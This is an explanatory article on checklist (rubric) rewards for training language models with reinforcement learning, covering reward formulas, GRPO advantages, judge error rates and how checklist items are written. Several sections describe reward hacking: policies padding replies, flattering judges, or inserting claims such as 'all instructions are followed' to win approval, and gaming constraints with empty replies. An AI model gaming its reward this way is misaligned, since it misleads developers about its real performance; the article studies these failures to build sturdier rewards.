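# Checklist rewards for instructions that code cannot check

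## What are checklist rewards for?

Checklist rewards are used to train language models to follow instructions that a computer program cannot fully check. Developers split an instruction into yes/no questions, a second language model answers them for each reply, and the answers become the score from which the first model learns. Training on scores from a program had worked well in mathematics and coding, and checklists extend this approach to ordinary requests that a program often cannot score.

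One such request asks for a 150-word paragraph about epidermolysis bullosa, an inherited disease that makes the skin blister easily. The paragraph should describe the symptoms, summarise the most common genetic causes, explain how parents pass the disease to their children, and use English simple enough for readers with no medical background. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) splits this request into five requirements, as an example to show a language model how to break down an instruction. A program can check only one of the five, the length. It could search for the word "recessive", but a paragraph can contain that word without explaining inheritance correctly, or at all. It could also apply a readability formula, but these formulas measure the length of words and sentences, and a paragraph of short words can still confuse those readers.

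A hard constraint is a requirement that a short program can check. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, lists JSON output (a structured data format), three bullet points and exactly 100 words as examples. Checking a soft requirement, such as the right emotional tone or relevance to the question, requires understanding meaning. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) classifies length, format and keyword requirements as hard and all others as soft. Some requirements need both a model and code to check. *AgentIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abstract of at least 100 words, where a model has to find the abstract in the reply before code can count its words.

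Real requests tend to contain requirements that code cannot check. Lior and colleagues collected 7,523 requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people try out models, and found an average of 3.25 requirements in each. The most common requirements concerned what content to include, avoid or emphasise. The standard tests of instruction following differ because their designers picked requirements that code could check. IFEval, the most popular, has 25 templates, each with a short Python function to check it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added 58 harder templates in a benchmark called IFBench, again keeping only those that were easy to pair with a Python function. A high score on these tests is therefore little evidence of how well a model handles tone or fidelity. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), which started from real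 users' requests, rejected rule-based checking as infeasible and used a language model as judge. *ComplexIF* (2026) tests both kinds of requirement, with one set of tasks for programs to check and another for a judge.

### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes replies, each reply gets a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Anything the developers want that the reward doesn't measure has no direct effect on this adjustment.

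A verifiable reward comes from a program or from comparison with a known answer. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the answer key; for a coding problem, it runs the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credits the DeepSeek-R1 model with making the approach popular. Such rewards take little compute, need no human labelling, and had a reputation for being hard to game. They also work for hard constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues used their Python functions as rewards and raised the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 82.4 to 92.2.

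The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of replies (16 in the experiments of Peng and colleagues), and the algorithm compares every reply with its own group:

advantage = (reward of the reply − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative one less probable. Suppose the policy generates four replies and the program passes one of them. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing reply gets an advantage of roughly 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If the one passing reply in the example had passed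 by mistake, it would be the only reply that training made more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. A person or a scoring model marks one reply as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. Developers usually collect the pairs before training begins. Under GRPO, the scorer grades new replies at every training step, so the policy has many chances to produce replies that exploit a weakness in the scorer, and training then makes such replies more likely.

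Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The training reward alone doesn't reveal hacking, because it can rise whether or not quality improves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal that depends on neither the training judge nor the training criteria.

### What the older rewards lack

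Programs mostly cannot check soft requirements, and training a model only on what programs can check can pull it away from the task. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. The constraint conflicts with the recipe, and models trained on constraint checks tended to favour the constraint.

Learned reward models are an older alternative that does respond to meaning. People compare pairs of replies, and a model trained on their choices learns to predict a single score for any new reply. Because people care about tone and relevance, the score can reflect both. However, it comes without reasons, and it also picks up the biases of the people who compared the replies. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) names two familiar ones, a preference for longer answers and a preference for agreeable ones. The score can also look arbitrary. In an example from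 *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the prompt asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Two replies each give a grammatical sentence about a forest that contains the word, but a highly ranked reward model scores one at 33.1 and the other at 8.0, a difference that nothing in the request explains.

A developer can instead prompt a strong language model to grade each reply with one overall score. This needs no human comparisons, and the developer can at least read the grading prompt. But the judge then decides what counts. In the same paper, a judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a reply that mixed a few Spanish words with English, Chinese characters and stray symbols. The paper's examples are hand-picked, and the same judge did give 0 to a garbled answer about dyspraxia, so they show that the failure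 happens but not how often. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observe a second problem, that an overall verdict compresses many requirements into one noisy decision and doesn't show which of them the reply violated. A reply about epidermolysis bullosa that omits inheritance and one that runs to 300 words might both get 70, and neither the developer nor the training algorithm could tell from the score which fault each reply had.

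### The checklist idea

A checklist reward keeps the language model as judge but fixes in advance what it judges. For the paragraph on epidermolysis bullosa, the checklist would have five items: does it describe the symptoms, does it summarise the common genetic causes, does it explain inheritance, can a layman follow it, and is it about 150 words long? The judge answers yes or no to each, though a program can count the words. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of items met, so a reply that meets every item except inheritance earns 4/5, and the judge's answers show which item it missed. Dash and colleagues compare this to scoring a program by the number of tests it passes, with a model's judgement in place of the tests. Evaluators used such lists, notably in the InFoBench benchmark, before anyone trained on them. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, the method of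 the 2025 paper with the Spanish greeting, then used them for training. Many papers call the list a rubric, a term that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace to educational measurement in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A rubric may also weight its items or include criteria that the instruction never stated.

### Five properties of a robust reward

Checklist rewards are appealing because they might let reinforcement learning train models to meet soft requirements, which code cannot check, while keeping the robustness of verifiable rewards. That robustness consists of several properties, and a reward can have only some of them.

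Repeatability is the simplest, and means that the same reply always gets the same verdict. A fixed program does this. A language model normally draws its answer at random from the likely ones, so its verdict can change between runs. To reduce this variation, the Spanish-greeting paper averaged 25 scores from the judge for every item, which made judging the slowest part of the procedure.

A check is accurate if its verdict matches the stated requirement, and a consistent check can still be inaccurate because it can repeat the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that gave four configurations of widely used maths checkers correct answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Code that checks instructions has the same problem. In the Spanish greeting example, the checklist included both a program and a judge.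 The program gave the garbled reply full marks, but the judge, this time working through the checklist items, gave it 0. Even a word limit needs interpreting. The user asked for "a 150-word paragraph", the split by Lior and colleagues turned this into "around 150 words", and a programmer would still have to decide whether 160 passes.

Resistance to persuasion means that a reply cannot win the checker's approval through flattery or other persuasive language. Flattery has no effect on a program that counts words. A judge reads the reply as language, and irrelevant language can sway it. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers got judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how models exploit programs by gaming explicit rules, but exploit judges through sycophancy, self-praise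 and padding. A program's resistance to persuasion helps little if its rule doesn't match the requirement well. If a programmer implements "explain the inheritance pattern" as a search for the word "recessive", a reply can pass by including the word without explaining anything.

Another property is stability, meaning that the checker stays accurate as the policy changes. An audit before training covers only the replies that the model writes at that point, and training is meant to change them. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger models. This compared different models rather than following one through training, so it suggests a risk but does not measure it. Code does not become more lenient in this way, but a policy can still shift towards replies that the code misjudges.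 In a logic task from the same survey, a program checked only whether the model had labelled the examples correctly, and trained models learned to list the labels without working out the rule behind them.

These four properties of code are therefore useful only when the code checks the requirement correctly. That is easy to do for "fewer than 400 words", but nobody knows how to write code that correctly checks for "simple English", so a judge is used for requirements like that.

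Coverage, the fifth property, means that the requirements on the list together capture what the user wanted. Even well-written code never guarantees this. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own, then the same request with the added constraint that the reply contain exactly five numbers. Three judge models gave the first reply an average rating of 9.33 out of 10. The second reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which the judges rated at 2.00. It still passed the checking program, which correctly found that the constraint was met but did not check whether the reply answered the request.

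A checklist can do better here, because it can include any requirement that someone can phrase as a question, even "does the reply answer the request?" But it can also misstate the instruction. The annotation guidelines in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, require annotators to reject checklists that omit a constraint, invent one, keep one that no longer applies, or word one too vaguely to test. They also cover bad paraphrases, such as an item about an unordered list when the request was for an ordered one, which would lead even a perfect judge to reward the wrong kind of list. Gupta and Joshi separate such faults in the specification from wrong verdicts by the checker, because a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

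Some requirements cannot be checked from the finished text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. A model that only skimmed the files could produce the same reply as one that followed the instruction, so no checklist item about the reply could distinguish them, whether code or a judge checked it.

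## How do yes/no answers become a reward?

The simplest checklist reward, the share of items met, began as a test score. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no items so that evaluators could see which parts of an instruction a model had followed. About half of the instructions, the Easy Set, came from an earlier collection and averaged 2.7 items each. Qin and colleagues added the Hard Set, which averaged 6.3. One expert wrote each instruction and its items, and a second checked them.

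One instruction in the Hard Set asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, half of them positive and half negative. Each review must open with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. The checklist has eight items:

1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review a single sentence?
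4. Are five reviews positive and five negative?
5. Does each review begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does the summary capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

Small deviations count as failures, so if one review out of ten has two sentences, the answer to item 3 is no. A program could check item 5, and probably items 3 and 7 if it can tell where sentences end. Items 4 and 8 depend on meaning.

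The score for a whole test is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR):

DRFR = items met across all instructions ÷ items across all instructions

DRFR pools the items from all instructions, so instructions with longer checklists count for more. Suppose a test has one instruction with two items and another with eight, and a model meets both items on the short checklist and four on the long one. Its DRFR is 6/10, or 0.6, while the average of the two instructions' shares (1 and 0.5) is 0.75. A training reward uses the share of items met by a single reply, so it does not pool items across instructions.

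Qin and colleagues tested whether items made grading more reliable. Three experts graded five models' replies to 50 of the instructions, first with one overall score from 1 to 5 and then item by item. The researchers turned the grades into comparisons between pairs of replies (better, worse or tied) and measured how well the experts agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa rose from 0.284 with overall scores to 0.532 with items, which still counts as only moderate agreement. Part of the gain may have come from the experts having read and scored each reply before they answered the items.

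An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 then answered the same items. It matched the experts' majority answer on 89% of them (87% in the Hard Set) and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts. When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to compare pairs of replies, the result agreed with the experts' for only 59% of the pairs. GPT-4's answers reversed the order in just 3% of pairs, and in the remaining 38% either GPT-4's answers or the experts' produced a tie while the other set produced a winner. Far stronger judges now exist, but a few wrong answers are still enough to create or hide a difference between two replies' scores, and GRPO trains on such differences within a group.

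### The reward formulas

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with the weighted share of items met:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

The verdict is 1 if the judge decides the reply meets the item, and 0 if not. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses weights out of 100 instead. If all weights are equal, the formula gives the share of items met.

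Even when all items have equal weight, a requirement covered by several items affects the reward more than one covered by a single item, so a developer may weight requirements unequally without noticing. A hotel reply without a summary fails items 6, 7 and 8 and gets 5/8, while a reply that spreads every review over two sentences fails only item 3 and gets 7/8. A developer who considers the summary a minor extra could give its three items a weight of 0.3 each, which would raise the score of the reply without a summary to 5/5.9, or about 0.85.

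Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and makes it comparable between prompts. In GRPO it has no further effect, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves them unchanged, so reward designs that differ only in these ways are equivalent in GRPO.

Some checklists also name faults to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues phrase these positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a weight of 0.9. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights. Ignoring the minus signs when adding up, their formula is:

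reward = (weights of desired items met + weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Avoiding a fault therefore earns the same credit as meeting a positively phrased item of the same weight. The size of the weight matters more than the wording. Suppose each of the eight hotel items has a weight of 1, and the checklist also lists adding comments after the summary as a fault. If the fault has a weight of −0.5, a reply that meets all eight items but adds comments gets 8/8.5, or 0.94, while a reply that misses one item and adds no comments gets 7.5/8.5, or 0.88. With a weight of −2, the reply without comments wins by 0.9 to 0.8.

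*Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues for weighting faults more heavily because checklists tend to name many things to include and only a few to avoid. Each extra sentence may therefore earn credit with little risk of a penalty. To correct this, the paper lets the judge raise a fault's weight until the penalty is at least as large as the credit the reply could gain by adding content.

All these rewards give partial credit. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, chose an all-or-nothing reward for their main experiments, which is 1 if the judge passes every item and 0 otherwise. They also tried a mixture:

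mixed reward = 0.5 × all-or-nothing reward + 0.5 × fractional reward

A complete reply gets 1 from the mixture, and an incomplete reply gets half of its share of items. Dash and colleagues use a more general version when a policy judges its own replies: a complete reply gets 1, and an incomplete one gets its share multiplied by an adjustable number, β. Setting β to 0.5 gives the half-and-half mixture, 0 gives the all-or-nothing reward and 1 gives the fractional reward. For the hotel instruction, with equal weights and a judge that makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

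| Reply | Fractional | Mixed | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all eight items | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misses one item | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Has no summary (misses three) | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0 |

Instead of using a formula, a developer can show the judge the whole checklist with its importance labels and ask for one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way, and they warn that fixed weights can be brittle. But the developer can't see how the judge weighs the items, and so can no longer tell how much a missed item lowered the score.

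### Verifiable rewards as one-item checklists

Gunjal and colleagues remark that an ordinary verifiable reward is a special case of the weighted share. If a checklist has the single item "does the final answer match the known answer?", with a weight of 1, and a program decides whether it is met, the formula returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in mathematics training.

The remark is correct about the form of the score, but the formula only combines verdicts, regardless of where they came from or how often they are wrong. It fits equally well when a language model judges a single item, "is this a good reply?", even though checklists are supposed to improve on that kind of overall verdict. A program's repeatability and resistance to persuasion do not carry over when a developer keeps the formula but replaces the program with a judge.

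### How the judge's errors add up

Having several items also gives the judge several chances to err, and the effect of those errors depends on how the reward is computed. Suppose the judge passes an unmet item 10% of the time and fails a met item 5% of the time, and that its errors on different items are independent. These rates are illustrative. Real judges vary widely, and on medical questions Mahmoud and colleagues found models that wrongly passed between 4% and 37% of all items.

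A perfect reply to the hotel instruction needs eight correct verdicts to get all-or-nothing credit. The chance of that is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so a perfect reply gets nothing about a third of the time. A reply that fails only item 8, because its summary leaves out the key points, gets full credit if the judge wrongly passes item 8 and correctly passes the other seven. The chance of that is 0.10 × 0.95⁷, or about 7%.

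Under the fractional reward, the perfect reply has an expected score of 0.95. The flawed reply's is (7 × 0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 8, or 0.84. For any number of misses, the relation is:

expected share = 0.10 + 0.85 × true share

The factor 0.85 is the difference between the judge's pass rate on met items (0.95) and its pass rate on unmet items (0.10). Errors of this kind slightly shrink the differences between replies' scores but keep the replies in the right order on average.

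A single comparison can still go wrong. If the judge grades the perfect reply and the flawed reply once each, the fractional reward puts the perfect one ahead 70% of the time, ties them 24% of the time and reverses them 6% of the time. For the all-or-nothing reward, the figures are 62%, 36% and 2%. The fractional reward separates the two replies more often, but it also reverses them more often, because the flawed reply can come out ahead if the judge's errors favor it even slightly. Under the all-or-nothing reward, that can happen only if the judge makes one particular error.

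The all-or-nothing reward becomes harsher as the checklist grows. At the same error rates, a perfect reply gets credit 81% of the time with four items but only 36% of the time with twenty, the maximum checklist length in the AdvancedIF benchmark.

One remedy is to ask the judge about each item several times. Dash and colleagues pass an item if the share of yes answers reaches a threshold. If a majority of three independent answers decides, the false-pass rate drops from 10% to 2.8% and the false-fail rate from 5% to 0.7%, and a perfect reply gets all-or-nothing credit 94% of the time. Voting removes only random errors, though. A judge that misunderstands "key points" will probably do so all three times. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, collected three verdicts for each item and found that they differed from the consensus only 1.3% of the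 time. Voting changes little with a judge that consistent, and any errors beyond that rate must be ones the judge repeats.

Dash and colleagues compare a checklist with a single overall yes/no verdict more formally. In their analysis, a reply should get 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the judge's errors are independent, averaging the verdicts on K items gives a reward with a variance of at most 1/(4K), so longer checklists give less noisy rewards. But averaging also adds a bias, because it gives partial credit to incomplete replies, which should get 0.

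This bias is large for a near miss. The flawed hotel reply gets 0.84 on average when the target is 0, so its expected squared error is about 0.72. An overall verdict on a flawed reply has a squared error of 1 if the judge wrongly approves the reply and 0 otherwise, so its expected squared error equals the rate of wrong approvals. An overall judge would have to approve near misses like the hotel reply about 72% of the time to do as badly as the checklist. For a reply that misses four of the eight items, the two methods do equally badly when the judge wrongly approves 28% of the time. Dash and colleagues prove that a longer checklist reduces the noise but cannot remove the bias.

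However, their comparison makes partial credit look somewhat worse than it is, because it measures every reward from the same fixed baseline, whereas GRPO measures each reply against the mean of its own group. If all the replies in a group are near misses with rewards around 0.84, subtracting the mean removes the excess they share. The bias matters when a group contains both complete and incomplete replies, because partial credit then shrinks the gap between them.

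### When one sentence fools the judge on every item

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that the judge's errors are independent. The judge reads the same reply for every item, so something that causes an error on one requirement may cause errors on all of them. Early in their training experiments, He and colleagues saw replies containing statements such as "all instructions are followed", which could lead the judge to mark requirements as met when they were not.

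Suppose a reply misses all eight hotel items but includes a sentence of this kind, which causes the judge to pass every item in one reading out of ten. If the judge is otherwise correct, the false-pass rate per item is still 10% and the expected fractional reward is still 0.10, as with independent errors. But under the all-or-nothing reward, the reply now gets full credit 10% of the time, whereas with independent errors it would get full credit once in 100 million readings. A developer who measured only the error rate per item could not tell the two cases apart.

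Averaging doesn't help here either. In the variance formula of Dash and colleagues, errors that tend to occur together add covariance terms, which offset the benefit of having more items. If a judge that gets one item wrong always gets all eight wrong, the average of eight verdicts is as noisy as one verdict.

Training can also turn the judge's occasional error into a regular one, since the policy may find a sentence that fools the judge every time. For the reply with one real miss, such a sentence raises the expected fractional reward from 0.84 to 1 and the expected all-or-nothing reward from 0.07 to 1. The gain is much larger with the all-or-nothing reward, but GRPO can erase the difference in incentive. If 15 replies in a group of 16 get 7/8 and the one with the sentence gets 1, that reply's advantage is about 3.9. It would be the same if the other 15 had got 0, because GRPO divides by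 the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. Partial credit gives some protection only if the replies without the sentence differ in their scores.

### When every reply in the group fails

Even with a perfect judge, the all-or-nothing reward has another problem. If every reply in a group misses at least one item, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The fractional reward would still distinguish a reply whose summary is one sentence too long from one that ignored the request.

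How often this happens depends on how hard the instruction is for the policy. If the policy meets each of the eight items 80% of the time, independently, then 17% of its replies are perfect, and 23% of groups of eight replies contain no perfect reply. If it meets each item 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of its replies are perfect, and it learns nothing from the 87% of groups that contain no perfect reply. For this reason, Dash and colleagues consider all-or-nothing rewards too sparse for instructions with many requirements.

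An imperfect judge can make such groups harmful to training. If eight replies each miss one item, the error rates above give each a 7% chance of getting full credit by mistake, so about 44% of such groups will contain at least one false success. Everything the policy learns from those groups comes from the judge's errors. Fractional rewards have a similar problem, because the same eight replies would get slightly different scores by chance and GRPO would magnify the differences. Random errors tend to cancel over many groups, but errors that depend on something in the reply, such as a reassuring sentence, accumulate.

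### All-or-nothing against partial credit in training

He and colleagues compared the rewards directly. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, with each of the three rewards and tested the results on AdvancedIF, their benchmark of 1,645 prompts with checklists by human experts. The benchmark covers complex instructions in a single message, instructions that carry over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing orders to the model). The published scores are:

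| Training reward | Single message | Carried over | System prompt | Average as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The mixed row's published average of 55.7 looks like a copying error, because it repeats the row's single-message score, while the row's three parts average 52.8. The published averages suggest that stricter rewards work better, with the mixture in the middle. If 52.8 is correct, the mixture did slightly worse than the fractional reward, and the averages no longer rise steadily with strictness.

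The fractional row is also strange. Training with partial credit apparently lowered the single-message score by 11 points and raised the carried-over score by 13, to well above what the all-or-nothing reward achieved. In every other row of results in the paper, including those for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, the single-message score is the higher of the two. Either partial credit has very different effects on the two kinds of instruction, or someone swapped the two numbers. The all-or-nothing reward has the higher average either way.

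He and colleagues suggest that this lead may come from how AdvancedIF scores replies. The test is all-or-nothing and counts a reply only if it meets every item, so only one of the three models trained on the quantity that the test measures. A test that counted the share of items met might have favoured partial credit, but they report no such test.

They also suggest that the fractional reward may be noisier because the judge sometimes misjudges individual items. This is less convincing, because the all-or-nothing reward relies on the same verdicts. A single wrong verdict can change that reward from 1 to 0, but would change a fractional reward for eight items by only 1/8.

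The starting model matters too. Llama 4 Maverick already met every item for about half of the test prompts. If it did similarly well on the training prompts, most groups contained some replies that passed, and the sparseness of the all-or-nothing reward did little harm. A weaker model could have failed to improve. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that training for complete success worked best for a capable model on a test that demands complete success.

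### Weights that depend on the replies

Partial credit keeps a signal in hard groups, but many items add nothing to it. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of items, depending on the dataset and the policy, got the same verdict for every reply in a group. For example, if all eight replies include hotel reviews, item 1 cannot help rank them.

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, therefore set the weights anew for each group of replies. Their method, discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), gives more weight to items whose scores vary more across the group. For yes/no verdicts, if a share p of the replies passes an item, then:

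variance = p × (1 − p)

The variance is 0 if all replies pass or all fail, and peaks at 0.25 if half pass. In the simplest version, these variances replace the fixed weights in the weighted share. Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate for the model Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's replies with a reference model's. They explain that the weighting stops trivial or redundant items from diluting the reward.

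In GRPO, though, an item that gets the same answer for every reply doesn't change the advantages, because it only adds the same amount to every score and shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same proportion. Variance weighting therefore affects the advantages only by changing the relative weights of the items on which the replies differ.

Suppose four of eight hotel replies keep every review to one sentence, and only one reply has a summary that captures the key points. The sentence item then has a variance of 0.25, and the summary item has a variance of 0.11. A good summary therefore earns less than half as much reward as keeping every review to one sentence, although the summary may be what the policy most needs to learn. Variance can also come from the judge. If an item is so vague that the judge answers almost at random, about half of the replies pass and the item gets the highest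 possible weight.

Yazdani and colleagues compared DIVA with the plain weighted share by training Qwen3.5-4B once with each method on four datasets. On average, the model earned 70.0% of the available points before training, 73.1% after training with DIVA, and 73.8% after training with the plain share. Because these were single runs, such a small gap is weak evidence about which method is better. The test also measured exactly the quantity that the plain share rewards, and it used yes/no verdicts where Cook and colleagues used graded scores. The test therefore does not refute the result on AlpacaEval, but it provides no evidence that variance weighting helps in general.

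*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later method, also accounts for overlap between items. For example, a hotel reply with no summary fails items 6, 7 and 8 for the same reason. The method lowers the weight of items whose results rise and fall together across the group, raises the weight of items that distinguish the replies, and blends the resulting weights with ones that a model assigned in advance. It also replaces the yes/no questions with comparisons, so the judge decides which of two replies does better on each item. If the judge handles one item at a time, eight replies and eight items require 224 comparisons instead of 64 verdicts. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 on four writing and chat benchmarks after training with the full method, and 60.2 when only the assigned weights were used. The same model served as judge in training and in the tests, so part of the gain may reflect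 that judge's preferences.

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a method from the theory of exams. A sum can give two replies the same 7/8 even though one failed an item that nearly every reply passes and the other failed a hard one. Their method gives each item a difficulty and a measure of how sharply the chance of passing it rises with the quality of the reply. The reward is the level of quality that best explains all the verdicts together.

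On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of items met by 1.7 points over the plain weighted share. On two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some verdicts. The method preserved the original training signal better than counting items when the errors were concentrated on particular items, but counting items did better when the errors were spread evenly across all items or the judge was lenient towards long replies. The method also assumes that one underlying quality drives success on every item. That is doubtful for the hotel reviews, since a policy can balance praise and complaints well but count sentences badly.

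## Where do the checklist items come from?

Every reward formula requires a checklist, and training needs checklists for thousands of instructions. People or a language model can write the items. If a model writes them, the developer must decide what to show it besides the instruction, and whether it may add expectations that the user never stated.

### What makes a good checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a reply as acceptable if and only if the answer to every checklist item is yes. A checklist must therefore be comprehensive, meaning that it covers most of what matters, or an unacceptable reply could pass. Its items must also be natural, meaning that they follow from the instruction, or an acceptable reply could fail. To make judging easier, the paper also calls for items that are objective, leaving little to opinion, and atomic, testing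 only one thing each. Easy judging matters because undeserved credit often harms reinforcement learning more than undeserved failure does, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *XIFBench*, a benchmark of instruction following in six languages, provide material that illustrates all four:

| Quality | Instruction | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Which color goes best with teal? | Does the reply name a color that pairs well with teal? | Does the reply explain why that color suits teal? |
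| Comprehensive | As a journalist covering border news, say whether the US border is open to Canada | One item on the border and one on the journalist's perspective | Only the item on the border |
| Objective | Explain Fermat's Last Theorem concisely, in at most three sentences | Does the explanation have at most three sentences? | Is the explanation concise? |
| Atomic | Keep a neutral but informative tone | Is the tone neutral? (A separate item covers "informative") | Is the tone neutral but informative? |

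A checklist's objectivity can conflict with its comprehensiveness. Li and colleagues keep the item about concision, even though judging it takes opinion, because the user asked for concision and a comprehensive checklist must include it. Deleting every item that calls for opinion would make a checklist very objective, but it would also remove the soft requirements that make checklists useful.

Newer prompts for writing checklists add further requirements. The prompt in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) tells the model to avoid overlapping items and to make each item understandable without the others. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also requires each item to make sense on its own, because its judge is given only the reply and a single item, without the instruction, and so couldn't use an item like "Does it follow the format above?"

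### Checklists written by people

For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues had experts from the data company Surge write the prompts. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its checklist, and so knew what the prompt was supposed to achieve when deciding what to check. Other people then reviewed the checklists in several rounds. The experts kept only prompts on which a language model had failed, so the prompts are harder than those in ordinary use.

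The 1,645 dialogues divide unevenly among the benchmark's three kinds of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Dialogues | Average items |
|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in a single message | 402 | 7.4 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier messages | 736 | 6.1 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 507 | 9.8 |

That comes to about 12,400 items. In longer conversations, the items cover only the final reply, but they may refer back to earlier replies. In one example, a user asks for hikes in the Ozarks, and one of the seven items is whether the reply replaced two trails from the previous turn with different ones.

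Some expert items combine several requirements. Another item in the Ozarks list requires division into sections and a header in bold, italics and underlining. One reply put its headers in bold but left out the italics and underlining, and the expert marked the whole item as unmet. That verdict is correct, but under a fractional reward based on it, this reply would earn the same credit for the item as one with no formatting.

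Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure for *RubricBench*, a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of replies. Two annotators independently wrote between two and ten items for each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only items on which they agreed. The annotators did not see the replies, so they could not tailor the items to one they preferred.

Writing items this carefully takes a lot of expert time. Chen and colleagues report that HealthBench, a medical benchmark, needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 items for 5,000 conversations, and that another benchmark took more than ten hours of expert time per task. That much work is much easier to justify for a test that many developers will reuse than for training data. He and colleagues used human-written prompts for training but had a model write the checklists.

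### Splitting the instruction directly

The alternative that takes the fewest resources is to give a language model the instruction and ask it for a checklist. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes generating the list in a single pass as a common way to avoid training a generator.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write checklist items from each instruction. They prompted it to rely only on the explicit wording, infer nothing, and tie every item to a specific part of the instruction. Two people then checked the items for 60 instructions and found that 99.8% of the items were explicit in the instruction, 95.9% were atomic, and 56 of the 60 checklists (93.3%) were complete.

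These are good results, but the task was fairly easy. GPT-4o had itself written 50 of the 60 instructions by combining a simple request with up to five separate constraints, so splitting them mostly meant recovering already separate parts. Real users mix requirements with background and leave some requirements unsaid.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* raises a different worry, that directly generated items may just repeat the instruction. If the user asks for an engaging story, "Is the story engaging?" is a natural item, but it gives the judge no more help than the instruction did.

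### Looking at flawed replies first

The same paper therefore proposes a candidate-based method, which treats a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes a reply fail. It has three steps:

1. Several models write replies of varying quality to the instruction.
2. A stronger model reads the instruction and the replies, and writes a checklist of all the ways in which they could fail.
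3. The stronger model gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

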